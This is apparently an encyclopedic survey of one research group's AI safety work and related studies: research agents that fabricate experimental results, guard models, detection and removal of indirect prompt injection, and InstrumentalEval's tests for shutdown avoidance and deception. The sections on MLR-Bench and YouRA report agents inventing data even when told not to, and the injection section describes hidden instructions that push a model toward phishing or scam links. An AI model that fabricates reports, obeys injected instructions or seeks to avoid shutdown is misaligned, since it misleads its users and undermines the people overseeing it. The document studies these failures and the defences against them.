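A related fault is hallucination, in which a model confidently states something with no basis in the input, such as describing a dog that isn't in the picture. The National University of Singapore lists a project by Hooi on hallucination in vision-language models and their weakness at identifying how things in an image relate to one another. The project aims to build tests for both problems and to detect hallucinations while the model is generating text.

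### Research agents that make up results

Agents, models that carry out long tasks by running programs and using tools, can also report work they never did. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), also presented at NeurIPS, tested this in machine learning research. The benchmark has 201 open-ended tasks taken from workshops at three major conferences. An agent has to come up with an idea, write a proposal, run experiments and write the paper.

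The experiments were too costly to run on all 201 tasks, so the team chose ten. The agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported results based on made-up or placeholder data in eight of them. Later papers often quote this as 80%, but the figure comes from a small sample and only one agent.

The logs showed that when a program crashed or a software component was missing, the agent often made up plausible numbers and carried on, even when explicitly told not to fabricate results. Some human reviewers noticed figures that made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 where random choice should give about 0.5. The automated judge, which could also read the code and logs, caught more cases.

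That judge combines the scores of two LLMs, Gemini and Claude. Chen and colleagues found that its scores differed from human experts' scores by about as much as the experts' scores differed from each other. But the two LLMs sometimes disagreed sharply. For one set of ten papers, Gemini's average soundness score was 2.0 out of 10 and Claude's was 5.6. The finding about made-up data is more reliable than the quality scores because anyone can check it against the code.

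Newer models still had the problem in 2026. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) reran the ten tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. With MLR-Bench's own simple agent, two automated checkers both classified only 11 of 30 papers as using real data. The other 19 weren't necessarily fraudulent, since a paper can use synthetic data openly.

With the same models, 27 of 30 papers from the team's own system, YouRA, used real data. YouRA keeps a permanent record of its experiments and checks for fake data after each run, so the software around a model matters. The comparison isn't entirely even, because YouRA also had more tools and a second model, GPT-5.2, to direct the work. YouRA's papers still contained invented methods and other errors.

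An honest report can also be poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled all the engineering, but the original authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, which they knew an AI had written. They objected, among other things, that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result, and the team plans to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

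## Defences for language models and public statements on safety, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, Hooi's group worked on defending language models against requests for help with crimes and against false instructions. Either can lead a model to do harm even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Companies train LLMs to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a request worded so that an LLM answers what it was trained to refuse. Retraining the LLM against each new jailbreak is expensive and can make it worse at ordinary tasks. A guard model is a separate model that checks an LLM's inputs and answers for harm, and a company can replace it without changing the LLM.

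In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker targets a user by hiding instructions in a document or web page that a model reads while doing a task for that user. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page that contains an instruction to recommend a scam site.

The group has also published attack studies, including FlipAttack (ICML 2025) and VPI-Bench (ICLR 2026), which showed that attackers could evade existing safeguards.

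### GuardReasoner

Earlier guard models mostly return a verdict without a reason, and many sort harm into a fixed list of categories. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained a guard model to write out its reasoning first. Yue Liu led the work, which appeared in January 2025 and in an expanded version that September. The model answers three questions about each exchange:

1. Is the user's request harmful?
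2. Is the LLM's answer harmful?
3. Did the LLM refuse?

For instance, if a user asks for help with a burglary and the LLM declines, the request is harmful, the answer is harmless and the LLM has refused.

The training data came from four public collections of requests and answers that had verdicts but no reasons. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each sample with its correct verdicts and had it write reasoning that led to them. This produced 127,544 samples, averaging 3.6 reasoning steps each. The team then fine-tuned three open Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to produce both the reasoning and the verdicts.

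GPT-4o was given each verdict in advance, so it only had to generate reasoning for one side. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) object in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that a guard trained this way learns to support a decision already made and never considers the other reading of an ambiguous request.

The second stage of training concentrates on borderline samples. The fine-tuned model judges each training sample several times, with some randomness, and the team keeps the samples that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. Three more models, trained on different parts of the data, find further samples of this kind. One right output and one wrong output for the same sample then form a pair, and the loss for the pair is

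−α · log σ(β · [log(p/p₀) − log(q/q₀)])

Here p is the probability the model gives the right output, including its reasoning, and q is the probability it gives the wrong one. p₀ and q₀ are the same probabilities before this stage of training, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as p rises relative to q. The constant β, which the team set at 0.01, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss is a weighted form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method.

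The weight α makes harder samples count for more:

α = 1 + (wrong attempts − right attempts, scaled to between −0.2 and 0.2)

Suppose the model makes four attempts and gets three wrong. The difference between wrong and right attempts is 3 − 1 = 2, the largest possible with four attempts if at least one is right. Liu and colleagues don't specify the scaling, but if 2 is scaled to 0.2, the weight is 1.2. An even split gives 1.0, and one wrong attempt in four gives 0.8. Samples with no right attempts drop out because they supply no right output to prefer.

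Most of the improvement came from the first stage. When the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model only on the verdicts in the largest collection, its average F1 over the three tasks was 78.89%. Adding the verdicts from the other three collections lowered this to 67.48%, so the gain did not come simply from having more data. Fine-tuning on the reasoning raised the average to 83.34%, and preference training then raised it to 84.04%.

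Liu and colleagues tested the finished models on 13 benchmarks, of which six were for requests, five for answers and two for refusals. The table gives the average F1 for each task, with larger benchmarks counting for more.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.09 | 81.22 | 89.96 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 77.68 | 79.06 | 88.51 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.99 | 77.95 | 89.94 |
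| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 78.00 | 74.45 | 83.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.66 | 77.04 | 90.13 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 68.47 | 64.97 | 56.32 |

The smallest GuardReasoner nearly matched WildGuard, a guard model with seven times as many parameters. The general-purpose models were at a disadvantage because they often declined to process the harmful text. GPT-4o declined 37% of the samples, and the test counted each of these responses as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal".

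GuardReasoner's lead over WildGuard on harmful requests is less solid than the averages suggest, because it comes entirely from ToxicChat, a set of real user queries. GuardReasoner's 8B model scored 78.79 there and WildGuard scored 70.80. On HarmBench, WildGuard led by 98.90 to 91.86, and on the other four benchmarks the two were within a point of each other. ToxicChat supplies 41% of the test requests, and GuardReasoner was trained on other samples from the same source, while WildGuard was not. If all six benchmarks count equally, GuardReasoner averages 86.9 and WildGuard 86.6.

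The benchmarks also contain wrong labels. Three annotators re-examined samples that GuardReasoner 8B had apparently got wrong, and they could see its verdicts and reasoning. Their corrections raised its average over the three tasks from 84.09 to 90.98. The corrected score is probably too high, because the annotators checked only the model's apparent mistakes and its reasoning may have swayed them. Liu and colleagues themselves call agreement with the verdict a crude test of an explanation.

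### Guard models in 2026 and the cost of reasoning

The competing models in these tests date from 2024. Two guard models from 2026 were released with direct comparisons to GuardReasoner, and both address the reasoning step, which takes time. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, GuardReasoner's 8B model wrote 260 tokens per query and took 36 milliseconds, compared with 17 tokens and 14 milliseconds for a version without reasoning.

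Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, removed the written reasoning. Their model, CoLaGuard, learned from GuardReasoner's training data, but over the course of training the team replaced the written steps with six internal ones. In each internal step, the model feeds its own internal state back into itself instead of writing words. CoLaGuard 8B matched GuardReasoner 8B, with an average F1 of 83.78 against 83.77, and was 13 times as fast. It took 0.34 seconds per query where GuardReasoner took 4.4. (Liu and colleagues used software built for fast processing, so their times aren't comparable with these.)

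LLaMA Guard 3, which doesn't reason, took only 0.11 seconds but scored 75.55. CoLaGuard therefore keeps the accuracy of reasoning in a fraction of the time, but nobody can read its reasons. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that this may make any biases from the training data harder to detect.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu kept the written reasoning but changed its form. Their model, ARBITER, first makes the best case that a request is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and then decides between them. They trained three versions, each on data from a different one of their three request benchmarks. Each version beat GuardReasoner 8B on its own benchmark, by 87.23 to 83.11, 89.10 to 89.02 and 82.30 to 74.80, but scored below it on the other two. GuardReasoner was trained on data from all three sources.

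Reasoning made ARBITER about ten times slower, at 0.66 seconds per request against 0.07 for a model that gives only a verdict. Its verdicts also did not always follow from its written reasons. Two people checked 200 outputs and found that the final label matched the reasoning in only about 85% of them. Islam and colleagues did not run the same check on GuardReasoner. GuardReasoner's accuracy compares well with that of both newer designs, but CoLaGuard's results suggest that a model can reach similar accuracy with less computation than written reasoning requires.

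### Guarding models that see images

Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) extended the method to vision-language models in *GuardReasoner-VL*, presented at NeurIPS. The training data has 123,000 samples of text, images or both. The team fine-tuned the model on GPT-4o's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. For this second stage, they picked samples that the model had got wrong all four times it tried. They also merged pairs of samples and labelled the result harmful if either part was, to teach the model to find harm among mostly harmless material. On harmful requests, the 7B version averaged 79.07 over eight benchmarks, against 56.53 for the best rival, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Part of this gap exists because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. On text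 alone, it scored 79.88, slightly below the text-only GuardReasoner.

### Finding and removing injected instructions

A guard model that looks for harmful content is a poor defence against indirect prompt injection, because a hidden instruction can look innocent on its own. In tests by Yulin Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), LLaMA Guard 3 never caught more than 39% of the tampered documents. They presented the work, *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. (Yulin Chen is not the Chen who led MLR-Bench.)

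They built two test sets of 900 questions, each question paired with a document that contains the answer. They then inserted an instruction aimed at phishing, advertising or propaganda into each document. If the instruction was to send people to a certain web address, the attack counted as a success when that address appeared in the model's response. The team placed the instructions at the start, middle or end of the documents and tried five known styles of attack.

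One existing detector, from the company Protect AI, worked only against attacks that openly told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. When Llama 3 8B was asked to act as a detector, it wrongly flagged 76% of the clean documents in one of the two sets.

The team therefore trained its own detectors on 18,891 documents, 60% of which contained an added instruction. The best detector, based on the small language model DeBERTa, caught 99% of the injections in documents from a different collection. The team trained it only on the plainest style of attack, but it also recognised the other four. The position of the instruction mattered more than the style. Detectors trained only on injections at the start or end of a document often missed those placed elsewhere, so the training data has to include every position.

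The main weakness was false alarms on unfamiliar text. The DeBERTa detector raised none on clean documents like those it had trained on, but it flagged 12.4% of the clean documents in the other collection of messier web pages. At that rate, if one document in a thousand contained an injection, the detector would raise about 125 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Once the detector has flagged a document, the next step is to take the instruction out. Chen and colleagues tried two ways:

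- **Sentence filter.** Split the document into sentences, run the detector on each, and delete those it flags.
- **Extraction.** Train a second model to copy out the injected instruction, then delete the longest stretch of the document that matches the copy.

The table shows how often one of the hardest attacks, which makes the user's task look already finished, succeeded against Qwen2-7B. The reminder repeats the user's request after the document. StruQ, an earlier method, trains the LLM itself to ignore injections.

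| Defence | Instruction at start | In middle | At end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 78% | 96% |
| Reminder | 15% | 15% | 54% |
| StruQ | 9% | 49% | 95% |
| Detector and sentence filter | 14% | 2% | 17% |
| Detector and extraction | 26% | 44% | 2% |

Extraction worked best at the end of a document, where attacks succeed most often, but did worse than the simple reminder in the middle. The sentence filter was more consistent, and against the other four styles of attack it kept the success rate on this model below 1% in every position.

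False alarms did little damage because the filter deletes only the sentences it flags. On clean documents, Llama 3 answered 78.0% of the questions correctly with the sentence filter and 77.8% without a defence.

In these tests, Chen and colleagues used fixed attacks and did not test their filters against attackers who adapt to them. FRAUDAR's designers, by contrast, had assumed an opponent who knew exactly how the detector worked. Chen and colleagues also describe the removal methods' performance as "not entirely satisfactory". *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a second paper at the same conference, instead turned the attackers' own techniques into a defence.

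### Testing for instrumental goals

Hooi's group has also studied harm that could start with the model itself. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by Yufei He, Hooi and four others, uses 76 tasks to test models for instrumental goals, which are aims, such as avoiding shutdown, that would help with almost any other goal. The tasks also cover hacking, self-copying, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to share people's aims. In one, an AI system manages a five-day project and a team member falls ill on the first day. The system must then report to a boss who may replace it if the project looks likely to fail.

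*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training, which was possible because its developers had released intermediate versions. The last phase of training was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a sign of an instrumental goal.

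| Stage of training | Tasks with such a sign | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came during preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The peak is uncertain, because the rate was only 34.2% at step 175, and with 76 tasks the margin of error at step 200 runs from 34% to 58%. The fall is better supported, since 13 tasks lost the sign between the first stage and the final model and only three gained it. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages.

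Verdicts from a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched GPT-4o's on 69% of responses on average. At step 200 they matched on only 55%, little better than chance, so the 46.1% figure depends heavily on the choice of judge. Agreement was highest for the final model, at 88%.

The benchmark measures what a model writes, so the final model may have weaker instrumental goals or may just express them less often. Alparslan and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they warn against treating the result as evidence that models trained this way are broadly safe.

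### Public statements

Hooi's personal page describes research aimed at making machine learning "more reliable" and useful in more kinds of practical settings. The page does not discuss extreme risks from AI or how governments should regulate AI.

In *GuardReasoner*, Hooi and 11 co-authors wrote that they wanted to reduce the harm LLMs may do to society, and that companies could build similar guard models. Neither this joint statement about one tool nor Hooi's part in a benchmark on avoiding shutdown shows how likely Hooi thinks an AI catastrophe is, or which laws Hooi would support.
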